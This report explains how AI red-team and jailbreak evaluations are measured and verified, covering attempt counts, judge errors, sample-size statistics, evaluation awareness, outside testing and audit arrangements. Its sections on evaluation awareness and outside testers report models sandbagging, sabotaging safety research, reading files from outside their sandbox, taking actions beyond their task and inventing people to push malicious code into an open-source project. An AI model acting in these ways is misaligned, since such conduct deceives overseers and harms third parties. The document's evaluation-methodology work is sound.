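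The 392 tries come from a real comparison. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak met 89% of its goals against a version of Meta's Llama 2, while an older method called GCG met 31%. Their jailbreak changes the settings that control how the model picks its words and leaves the request alone. They drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, which gave the jailbreak 392 tries per goal. GCG, which adds a calculated string of text to the request, got one try per goal, so the two percentages don't show which method is better.

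Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2 with the same 100 harmful requests, drawing 49 responses to each request at every setting. When they counted a single response, about 20% of requests succeeded at almost every setting. When they counted a request as successful if any of the 49 responses was harmful, the success rate rose as the settings made the model's word choice more random. The more random settings spread roughly the same average chance of success over more requests, so that many requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally.

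An invented example shows why the spread matters. One version of the refund assistant gives in on 2% of tries for every goal. Another always gives in on 2% of the goals and never on the rest. With one try per goal, attacks on both versions have a 2% success rate. With 50 tries per goal, at least one try succeeds on 64% of goals for the first version, but still only 2% for the second. A tester who has only the average for one try can't calculate the rate for 50, so the result of every try is worth keeping.

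An elaborate attack can also look better than it is because it was tried many times. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 up to 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% against the same model, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges. Still, anyone who reports a new attack should show that it beats sending the undisguised request the same number of times.

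Developers now sometimes report the number of attempts. When OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns, it counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts, and it shows how the result changes with *n*. The security company Gray Swan tested the same model on 1,810 selected prompt injections and estimated an attack success rate of 8.5% across 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

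The 8.5% looks much worse than OpenAI's own result, in which GPT-6 Astra resisted instructions hidden in third-party content 99.79% of the time. OpenAI's figure is an average over single queries. At that rate, at least one of fifteen independent tries would succeed about 3% of the time, so the number of tries explains part of the gap. The choice of attacks probably explains much of the rest, since Gray Swan drew its attacks from a public contest.

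The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt and which attempts are included. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the AI4I study of Anthropic's models, counts a whole tree search as one attempt, though each search can send the target many messages. Tree search succeeded in 5.0% of all attempts against Claude Fable 5, but the model often returned nothing. Among the attempts it did answer, the rate was 9.7%. The lower figure is closer to what an attacker would experience, while the developer can use the higher one to judge how well the model resists attacks when it replies.

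### What counts as success

Some attacks count as successes only because the model answered a harmless request, which worsens its score even though it did nothing wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a collection of 160 supposedly harmful requests. They also judged that only one of the ten requests filed under banned political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

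Even when the goal is harmful, researchers disagree about which responses count as achieving it. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists seven jailbreak studies that use different criteria, including whether the model refused, whether it replied directly, whether the reply was harmful and whether it broke a particular company's policy. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers and finds that only five developed their own definition of harm. Twenty-three gave no definition, and most of the others took one from earlier work or left it to the judge model.

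To see how much the choice of judge matters, Wan and colleagues scored the same responses, from attacks on the open models Llama 2 and Llama 3, with eight automated judges: a list of refusal phrases, three classifiers and four GPT-4o prompts. The first author also labelled 1,040 of the responses by hand, all from attacks made with GCG. By the human labels, 4.2% of the attacks on Llama 2 and 5.0% of those on Llama 3 succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The automated judges gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%.

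Two of the judges ranked the models in opposite orders, so using only one of them could have produced the wrong ranking. The HarmBench classifier put the attack success rate at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, mainly because it didn't count many of Llama 3's fake news stories and fake reviews as successes. OpenAI's Moderation classifier put the rates at 3.5% and 7.7%. It reads the response without the request, and it flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

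All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, nearly all of which were failed attacks. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 attacks that human labelers marked as successful. Judges can therefore have a high overall rate of agreement and still disagree about most of the successful attacks.

Part of the disagreement is over whether a judge should look for compliance or for consequences. Wan and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for fake news, writes an obviously silly story about a pizza-powered car. The model roughly complied, but the story would deceive hardly anyone. Their rule depends on the severity of the request. Instructions for weapons or hacking count even if they wouldn't work, while fake news has to be plausible enough to do harm. The rule is sensible, but only one person applied it, and that person couldn't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country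 was false.

Huang and colleagues chose a stricter standard, under which an attack succeeds only if the model understood the harmful intent and answered it completely. Their judge first removes text unrelated to the original question, such as role-play details, then assesses the rest. It matched human labels on 97.27% of 330 difficult responses. Those labels followed the same standard, so the agreement shows that the judge applies it well but doesn't show that it suits every harm. For example, if a chatbot revealed eight of the nine ingredients in a secret recipe, this standard would count the attack as a failure.

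Similarly, the refund assistant might write "I've refunded your $50" without using the refund tool, or use the tool while telling the customer that the claim was refused. A judge that reads only the chat would get both cases wrong. For each conversation, the chain should record separately what the assistant said and what happened to the money.

The cutoff on a scoring scale can matter as much as the criterion. One of the GPT-4o judges scored each response from 1 to 5. When Wan and colleagues counted a score of 3 or more as success, the success rate was 4.6%. When they counted only a 5, as some published studies do, the same scores gave a rate of 1.3%. They recommend publishing the judge's prompt, model version and cutoff.

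### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss a real success or count a failure as a success. Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Real successes add TPR × α to the reported rate, and failures add FPR × (1 − α), so on average:

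reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that one judge can make two equally safe models look different. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each model and the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes the judge counts (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Failures the judge wrongly counts (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
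| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

The measured rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 for model A and 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 for model B. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge, and a larger test would only make it look more certain. Using the same judge for both models, as most comparisons do, doesn't remove the gap.

Models differ in ways that confuse judges. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for harm, but seldom made this mistake with other models. The same research team used both a set of rules and a ChatGPT judge to score attacks on two other Claude models. Under the rules, the attack succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under the ChatGPT judge, it succeeded 64% of the time against Haiku and 36%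 against Sonnet.

False positives inflate the reported success rate most when real successes are rare. If 1% of attacks on the refund assistant succeed, and the judge marks 90% of those and 5% of the failures as successes, the reported rate is nearly 6%. About five in six of the reported successes are false.

The two kinds of mistake can also cancel out and make a poor judge look accurate. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's Moderation classifier missed 35 of the 48 successes in the human labels and wrongly flagged 45 other responses. It therefore flagged 58 in total, a success rate of 5.6%, which is not far from the human rate of 4.6% even though most of the flags were wrong. A developer who used the flagged responses to repair the model would have worked largely on refusals.

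A tester who knows the judge's two error rates can rearrange the formula to correct the result:

α = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For both models in the table, this gives 0.30 ÷ 0.60, or 50%. The tester can estimate the error rates by having people label a sample of responses, which should include some that the judge counted as failures. Each target and each type of attack needs its own sample, since the error rates may differ. Nonsense strings, for example, can produce rambling answers that some judges mistake for harmful ones. When the TPR and FPR are close together, the correction becomes very unstable, and the tester should find a better judge.

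### Panels of judges

Using several judges reduces the influence of any one. In the AI4I study, a fast scoring model first flagged 6,840 apparent successes. Franco then gave all of these to a panel of five models from different companies and counted an attack as successful only if at least four classified the response as harmful.

| Judge | Share of the 6,840 attempts called harmful |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 66.5% |
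| Qwen3.8 Max | 66.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.0% |

The four more lenient judges agreed with one another on 81% to 89% of attempts, while Gemini agreed with them on only 53% to 59%. This doesn't show that Gemini was wrong, because nobody checked a large number of verdicts by hand. Because the judges disagreed, the success rate depended heavily on the voting rule. On the two types of attack that all the tested models faced, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 was 10.4% if one vote was enough, 5.8% if four were required and 1.4% if all five were. The rule also changed which of two Claude models looked weaker. Franco kept every judge's verdict, so the results could be recalculated under each rule.

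If each judge recognises 80% of real successes and wrongly flags 10% of failures, and the judges make their mistakes independently, a panel with a four-vote rule would wrongly flag about one failure in 2,200. It would also recognise only 74% of real successes, fewer than a single judge. However, models trained on similar text probably share some mistakes, so the panel will let through more false successes than this calculation suggests.

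Franco's panel judged only the attempts that the scoring model had flagged. The published rates are therefore lower bounds, because they exclude any harmful responses that the scoring model missed. Having the panel judge a random sample of unflagged responses would show roughly how many were missed.

Human reviewers have to read whole responses, because a reviewer who stops after the opening line can wrongly overrule judges who scored an attack as a success. Franco read some randomly chosen responses that all five judges had scored as successes, and about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational remark. One declined to help with emotional abuse and then listed the manipulation tactics as things to recognise.

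### How much a clean result shows

Suppose the chain sends its assistant several hundred attacks and an accurate judge finds no successes. How reassuring this is depends on how rare a failure the chain is worried about. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out by comparing two possibilities: the model fails at a worrying rate *p*, or at a lower, acceptable rate *rp*, where *r* is a fraction such as one half.

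If the worrying rate is the true one, the chance that *n* independent prompts all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the acceptable rate is true, it is (1 − *rp*)ⁿ. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the likelihood ratio, the number by which a clean result multiplies the odds that the model has the worrying rate. To bring those odds down to a fraction τ of what they were, the tester needs:

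*n* ≥ ln τ ÷ ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *rp*)]

When failures are rare, this is roughly −ln τ ÷ [*p*(1 − *r*)], so a failure ten times rarer takes about ten times as many prompts. With *r* at one half, the requirements are as follows.

| Worrying failure rate | Clean prompts to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
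| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

If the chain starts with even odds that its assistant fails 1% of the time rather than 0.5%, then 458 prompts without a failure lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 9%. But if the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a run without failures on all 520 requests in AdvBench, the public list that Wan and colleagues used, multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which lowers its probability only from 50% to about 44%.

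How far the odds should fall depends on the harm a wrong decision would do. Kaur sets τ at 1 ÷ (*L* × the starting odds), where *L* is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times worse and the odds start even, τ is 0.01 and the last column of the table applies. The chain might well set *L* higher than 100 for a wrong answer about nuts, while *L* could be close to 1 for the sauce recipe.

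A test with no failures also sets an upper limit on the failure rate, without any assumption about starting odds. With no failures in 520 independent prompts, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate on such prompts is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. For 300 allergy questions with no failures, the limit is just under 1%, so customers who ask 10,000 allergy questions a month could still get almost 100 wrong answers. Kaur recommends that developers publish this limit, which is easy to calculate, instead of stating only that they saw no harmful output.

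A single failure can be harder to interpret than a clean run. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, one failure in 520 prompts raises the odds of that rate by about half. If the worrying rate is 1%, the tester would expect about five failures, so only one is evidence for the lower rate. A reproducible failure proves that the model is capable of it, and the developer may want to fix it whatever the rate.

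Comparing two models' failure rates takes far more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23%, so a developer who finds no significant difference with so few prompts has learned very little about whether the new model is better.

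### Independent prompts and better attacks

All these figures are calculated as if each prompt had an independent chance of revealing a failure. Prompts on a test list are seldom independent, because their writers often come up with a few dozen ideas and reword each one many times. If the assistant resists one version, it will probably resist the others.

Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions of each idea and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions of each idea and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the chain's 458 prompts are equivalent to about 241 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but similar prompts clearly make a clean result look stronger than it is.

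Drawing several responses to each prompt creates the same difficulty. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, having drawn five responses to each. That gives a fair estimate of how many prompts can produce a harmful response. But users receive individual responses, and Kaur notes that nobody outside the company can work out what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

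The test prompts also have to resemble those the assistant will receive. Kaur compared AdvBench and another well-known list, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts within each list were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The lists imitate attackers, so they might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against. A clean run on 458 refund requests in English doesn't alone show how the assistant will handle requests in Welsh.

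A longer list of attacks is often a poor way to get stronger evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often an attack works on an unsafe model (at rate *q*₁) than on an acceptable one (at rate *q*₀). When the attack fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of (1 − *q*₀) ÷ (1 − *q*₁).

Suppose the chain's fraud investigator runs a full campaign that would succeed in stealing refunds from 90% of leaky assistants and 10% of sound ones. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the assistant is leaky fall by a factor of nine (0.9 ÷ 0.1). A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match this when the worrying failure rate is 0.1%. Suppose another campaign succeeds against 90% of leaky assistants and 85% of sound ones, perhaps because its judge also counts refunds that the chain really owed. If this campaign finds nothing, the odds fall by a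 factor of only 1.5. Both campaigns have the same success rate against leaky assistants, so that rate alone isn't enough to tell which result to trust.

These rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to measure. To estimate *q*₁, testers need a model with a known weakness, which Kaur calls a positive control. The chain could remove the refund rules from a copy of the assistant without telling the testers and see how often they notice. To estimate *q*₀, testers need an assistant that the chain already considers sound, and the chain may not have one. Testers also have to count trials correctly. An investigator who sends 100 messages and adapts each one to the last reply has carried out one trial. For a second trial, someone else has to start again without seeing the first investigator's notes.

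### When the model recognises the test

Every calculation so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. That assumption can be wrong if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If the model is more careful when it recognises a test, a clean result partly reflects how easy the test was to recognise.

Recognising tests can greatly weaken the evidence from the chain's 458 clean prompts. Suppose the assistant never fails a test it recognises and behaves normally in the rest. If it recognises 41% of the prompts as tests, a clean result cuts the odds of the worrying 1% rate by a factor of about four instead of ten. If it recognises 95%, the odds fall by only about a tenth. Adding more prompts of the same kind helps less than the formula suggests if the assistant can recognise the whole set.

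Researchers noticed the problem before 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested or refused to take part about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. In October 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three staged scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the model often said it was being tested and that Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real behaviour.

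System cards from 2026 suggest that models have become more aware of being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity distinguished most tests from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

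Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The new model may be much better behaved, or it may more often have suspected a trap. Anthropic says this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. It also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal use, outside testing and studies of the model's internal activity.

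OpenAI's models show the same trend. Forkast reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found signs of awareness in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The true rate may be higher, because GPT-6 Astra puts less of its thinking into words than earlier models do. In a passage quoted by the news site Transformer, Apollo concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of awareness.

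A model's awareness that it may be in a test doesn't always invalidate the result. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI defines metagaming as reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and oversight gaming as acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to mean. A model that writes "this may be a test" and then does what it would have done anyway is metagaming, but its result is still valid. Testers see only what the model did in the test, so it is hard to tell whether it would have acted the same way without that reasoning.

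Testers can weaken the internal signals linked to a model's awareness of being tested, to see how it would behave without that awareness. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour rose in some cases, though the model remained at least as well aligned as its predecessors. With Claude Opus 4.6, it modestly increased cooperation with misuse, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic saw two possible explanations. The tests may understate how often the model would help with misuse in real life. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case real attackers would arouse the same suspicion.

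The second explanation is quite plausible for jailbreaks. If the refund assistant refuses a message because it reads like a red-team exercise, it will also refuse a fraudster who sends the same message. The test misleads only if real fraudsters write more naturally than the testers. Awareness of being tested is a bigger problem for tests of what an agent does unprompted, such as whether it takes a shortcut nobody mentioned, because the agent may stop being cautious when it sees no signs of a test.

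It also threatens tests of dangerous abilities, where a model could sandbag, or deliberately do badly to hide a skill. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to sandbag, could avoid detection by monitors that read its reasoning. This shows that the model can sandbag, but not that it does so uninstructed. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did sandbag uninstructed. Its scores fell slightly on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. But the tests were different, which could explain the disagreement.

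Tests built from real work may be harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and found about half as many serious problems as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation still found some failures, whereas the model had never attacked the planted targets in a separate hacking test. OpenAI later added a note to the card saying that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

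The restaurant chain can do something similar on a small scale by taking 1,000 genuine customer emails, removing the personal details, and turning 50 of them into attempted refund fraud with as few word changes as possible. If the assistant remarks on being tested much more often in the altered emails than in the unaltered ones, the chain should rewrite the altered emails before relying on a clean result.

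## Bringing in outside testers

When a developer attacks its own model, it also picks the attacks, judges them and decides which results to publish. Outside testers can check those choices and sometimes reach a different conclusion. Before releasing Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic rated the model's hacking ability below that of Claude Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested early snapshots of Opus 5 and found the two models about equally capable of attacking small company networks.

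Both results can be right, because Anthropic mostly tested whether the models could find or exploit single software flaws, while AISI tested whether they could work their way through a whole simulated network. But anyone who relied on Anthropic's tests alone would probably have underestimated what Opus 5 could do once inside a network.

### Who tests what

Most outside testers specialise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on safety, lists who tested their recent models and for what.

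| Tester | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Hacking, safeguards, sabotage by AI agents |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Biology, hacking |
| METR | Ability to automate AI research, loss of human control |
| Apollo Research | Deception, hidden goals, sandbagging |
| SecureBio | Biology |
| Irregular | Hacking |
| Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Universal jailbreaks |

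AISI's hacking tests use "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent has to complete a chain of steps. Opus 5 finished one of these, a company network with weak security, in eight of ten attempts. On a similar network with basic defences it reached step 22 of 23, further than any model before it. It did not finish a third range, which simulates an industrial control system. The results may overstate the danger to a well-run company because nobody was defending these networks. They may also understate it because AISI capped the amount of text the model could process in each attempt, and it expects the model would do better with a higher cap.

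AISI also gave Opus 5 the role of an AI research agent and tested whether it would sabotage safety research. In one test, the model was given a record to continue in which it had already begun the sabotage. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples (about 0.1%), compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5. AISI warned that the result may not reflect real use, because Opus 5 could tell the test scenarios from real ones with 95% accuracy when asked to compare them in pairs.

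Other outside testers work under contract. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours attacking Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards and completed one of the set tasks, using prompts tailored to that task. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. Neither firm reported a universal jailbreak, but so few hours of testing can't rule one out.

Governments are taking on more of this work. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and found that the model sometimes took actions outside its task, such as simulated attacks on a software supply chain, even when the instructions explicitly stated the limits. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that this happened in a minority of cases.

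### The terms of access

Before testing starts, a developer and an outside tester have to agree on which checkpoint the tester gets, which safeguards are on, whether the tester sees the model's reasoning, how long access lasts, who may publish the findings, and who pays.

Test results apply to the checkpoint that was tested, which may differ from the released model. AISI's sabotage tests compared a pre-release checkpoint of Opus 5 with the release versions of older models, so later training could have changed how Opus 5 compares with them. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing. Such changes may well be harmless, but only another test can confirm that.

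Whether the safeguards should be on depends on what the testers want to learn. AISI left the outside classifiers off when it looked for sabotage, because it wanted to know what the model itself would do. It needed the safeguards on when it tested OpenAI's, and OpenAI also gave it the design of the monitoring system and the reasoning of the monitor models. This made the testers better informed than most real attackers, but it helped them find weaknesses faster.

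Testers need access to a model's reasoning to make some measurements, such as how often the reasoning is inconsistent with the output. In AISI's test of continued sabotage, this happened in 1.6% of samples for Opus 5, compared with 15.6% for Mythos 5.

The Future of Life Institute asked companies about their terms in a survey for the index, which uses evidence up to early June 2026.

| Term | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) |
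|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest access | Helpful-only model, with reasoning for testers who need it | Pre-release checkpoints, with reasoning for misalignment tests | Model with safety filters off | Helpful-only model |
| Longest access | 2 to 3 weeks | Not stated | 2 to 3 weeks | Not stated |
| Number of queries | Above public limits, but capped | Not stated | Above public limits, but capped | Above public limits, but capped |
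| Publishing pre-release results | Needs OpenAI's approval | After company review and possible redaction | Google publishes its own summary | Not stated |
| Pay | Offered to all; some decline | Not stated | Google pays testers | Not stated |

The Chinese developer Z.ai also answered the survey and said it had commissioned no outside testing before release. The index found no public mention of such testing for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, and xAI's system card did not specify any.

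None of the companies in the table reported letting testers retrain the model or examine its weights. The EU's code of practice for developers goes further. Its examples of adequate access include the model's internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute. The code also bars developers from storing or analysing testers' prompts without permission. This protects the value of the test, since a developer that kept the prompts could train its next model to pass. Google said it keeps no logs of outside testing, while OpenAI offers the same on request when technically possible.

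The right to publish is the term most likely to affect what the public learns. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5, which was not true of any other report on its website. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR had published work after such a review without changing its conclusions or tone. That is reassuring about METR, but a less established tester might drop an awkward finding before the review. For Opus 5, Anthropic reproduced AISI's findings word for word, including their limitations, and other developers could easily do the same.

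Payment raises a similar concern. A firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its criticism, even if, as OpenAI and Google both say, payment never depends on the findings. OpenAI named only CAISI, AISI and METR as having no financial ties to the company and no material commercial dependence on it. It made neither claim about Apollo, SecureBio or Irregular.

### How long outsiders get

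In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the access times that developers and testers have published, quoting system cards and METR's reports. An AI model did the first search, and miclchen corrected and spot-checked the results. The table gives the main entries and later cases from press reports and Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. The last column counts weekdays.

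| Model and release | Tester | Time before release | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | About 3 weeks | 15 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
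| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Trajectory Labs | About 100 hours of work | Not comparable |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | No access | 0 |

These cases may not be typical, because developers often don't say how long outsiders had to test. AISI's published findings on Opus 5, for example, give no dates.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), in a passage that miclchen quotes, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. None of the periods in the table is that long. GPT-5 came closest. METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before release but tested for only about three weeks.

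A shorter testing period doesn't automatically violate the code. The standard covers "most" risks and methods, and developers can go without outside testers if a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or if they can't find qualified testers. Still, AISI had only 15% of the standard time with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic was about to release publicly.

Under the US government's voluntary framework, companies can submit models up to 30 days before release, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). Thirty days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the US maximum is about the same as the EU minimum. The framework is confidential. In a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked President Trump to release it.

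### What a short window rules out

Apollo Research received a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February, which left seven full working days between the second checkpoint and the release. Apollo has indicated that its testing time was shorter than the dates suggest. It concluded that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment.

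This was better than publishing a weak result that readers might have mistaken for approval. But it left the public without Apollo's judgement on whether the model would deceive its users, and Anthropic released the model anyway. A developer that wants an outside assessment to influence the release has to leave time for the tester to say that the standard tests aren't good enough.

Three days can be enough to run existing tests. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that testing one dangerous skill takes at least a few days. A short window mainly prevents testers from following up on what they find. A tester who sees something odd needs time to design a new test, repeat it enough to rule out chance, and check any fix on a new checkpoint. Tests for evaluation awareness are especially slow to prepare because they require scenarios that the model won't recognise as tests. AISI drew on joint research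 with Anthropic and others to make its Opus 5 scenarios more realistic.

Setup also takes the same amount of time regardless of how long the testing window is. Suppose a security firm needs two days to connect its tools to the restaurant chain's assistant. A 20-day window is less than seven times as long as a three-day window, but it leaves 18 days for attacks instead of one.

Testers are also short of staff, so more time alone would not solve every problem. METR did not directly evaluate GPT-5.5, partly because it lacked capacity and partly because it was already working with OpenAI on a longer pilot that regularly assesses risks from automated AI research and loss of control. Regular assessments are sensible for slow work because the tester can develop methods between releases and use the days before a launch to check the final checkpoint.

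### Developers' reasons for short, confidential access

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. An unreleased model is valuable to competitors, and details of how to defeat its safeguards are useful to attackers. Developers also want to avoid delays, since a competitor may release first. Some in the industry objected to a draft of the EU code because its demands for engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond existing practice.

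Outside tests can do damage. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs during AISI's cyber tests in 2026. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The project rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards. Anthropic said that its model's behaviour and failures in security controls had both contributed, and it paused some outside cyber tests.

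A few weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. Similar US organisations did get access, and British officials worried about protectionism. When the story appeared, Anthropic had not explained whether its decision was due to security, US policy or something else.

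The decision came at a bad time for independent checking. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI had seen the earlier model misbehave and was well placed to check that improvement, but it could not before release. Anthropic did use other outside testers, one of which saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic disclosed this and rated it as low severity.

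The case for confidentiality is stronger than the case for short access. A developer can keep dangerous details secret and still let the tester publish its conclusion, how long it had access and which safeguards were on. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the outside team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Some co-authors work for METR and Apollo, which would benefit from more demand for outside assessment, but financial auditors already handle confidential information in similar ways.

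Outside testing can delay a release, but a developer can reduce the delay by letting outsiders start earlier. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing only after the company had deployed the model widely among its own staff. Meta said its outside tests came before broad internal use. If hundreds of employees can already use a model, a few outside testers could probably start testing it at the same time.

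### Auditors under the White House accord

Outside testers attack a model, while auditors check whether the company's controls work. Such audits have been largely missing. The Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies and found none that mentioned an independent review of its own safety evaluations.

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it, each company should have four layers of control:

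1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave;
2. an internal team that checks those controls;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They aim to have the board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. The December deadline is for hiring the auditor, so a company could meet it before any audit begins.

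The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it does not create a common auditor or set a testing method. Two companies could therefore both report a successful audit after very different amounts of scrutiny.

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2028. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and although the developer can pay for the audit, it can't tie payment to the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers whether the developer followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

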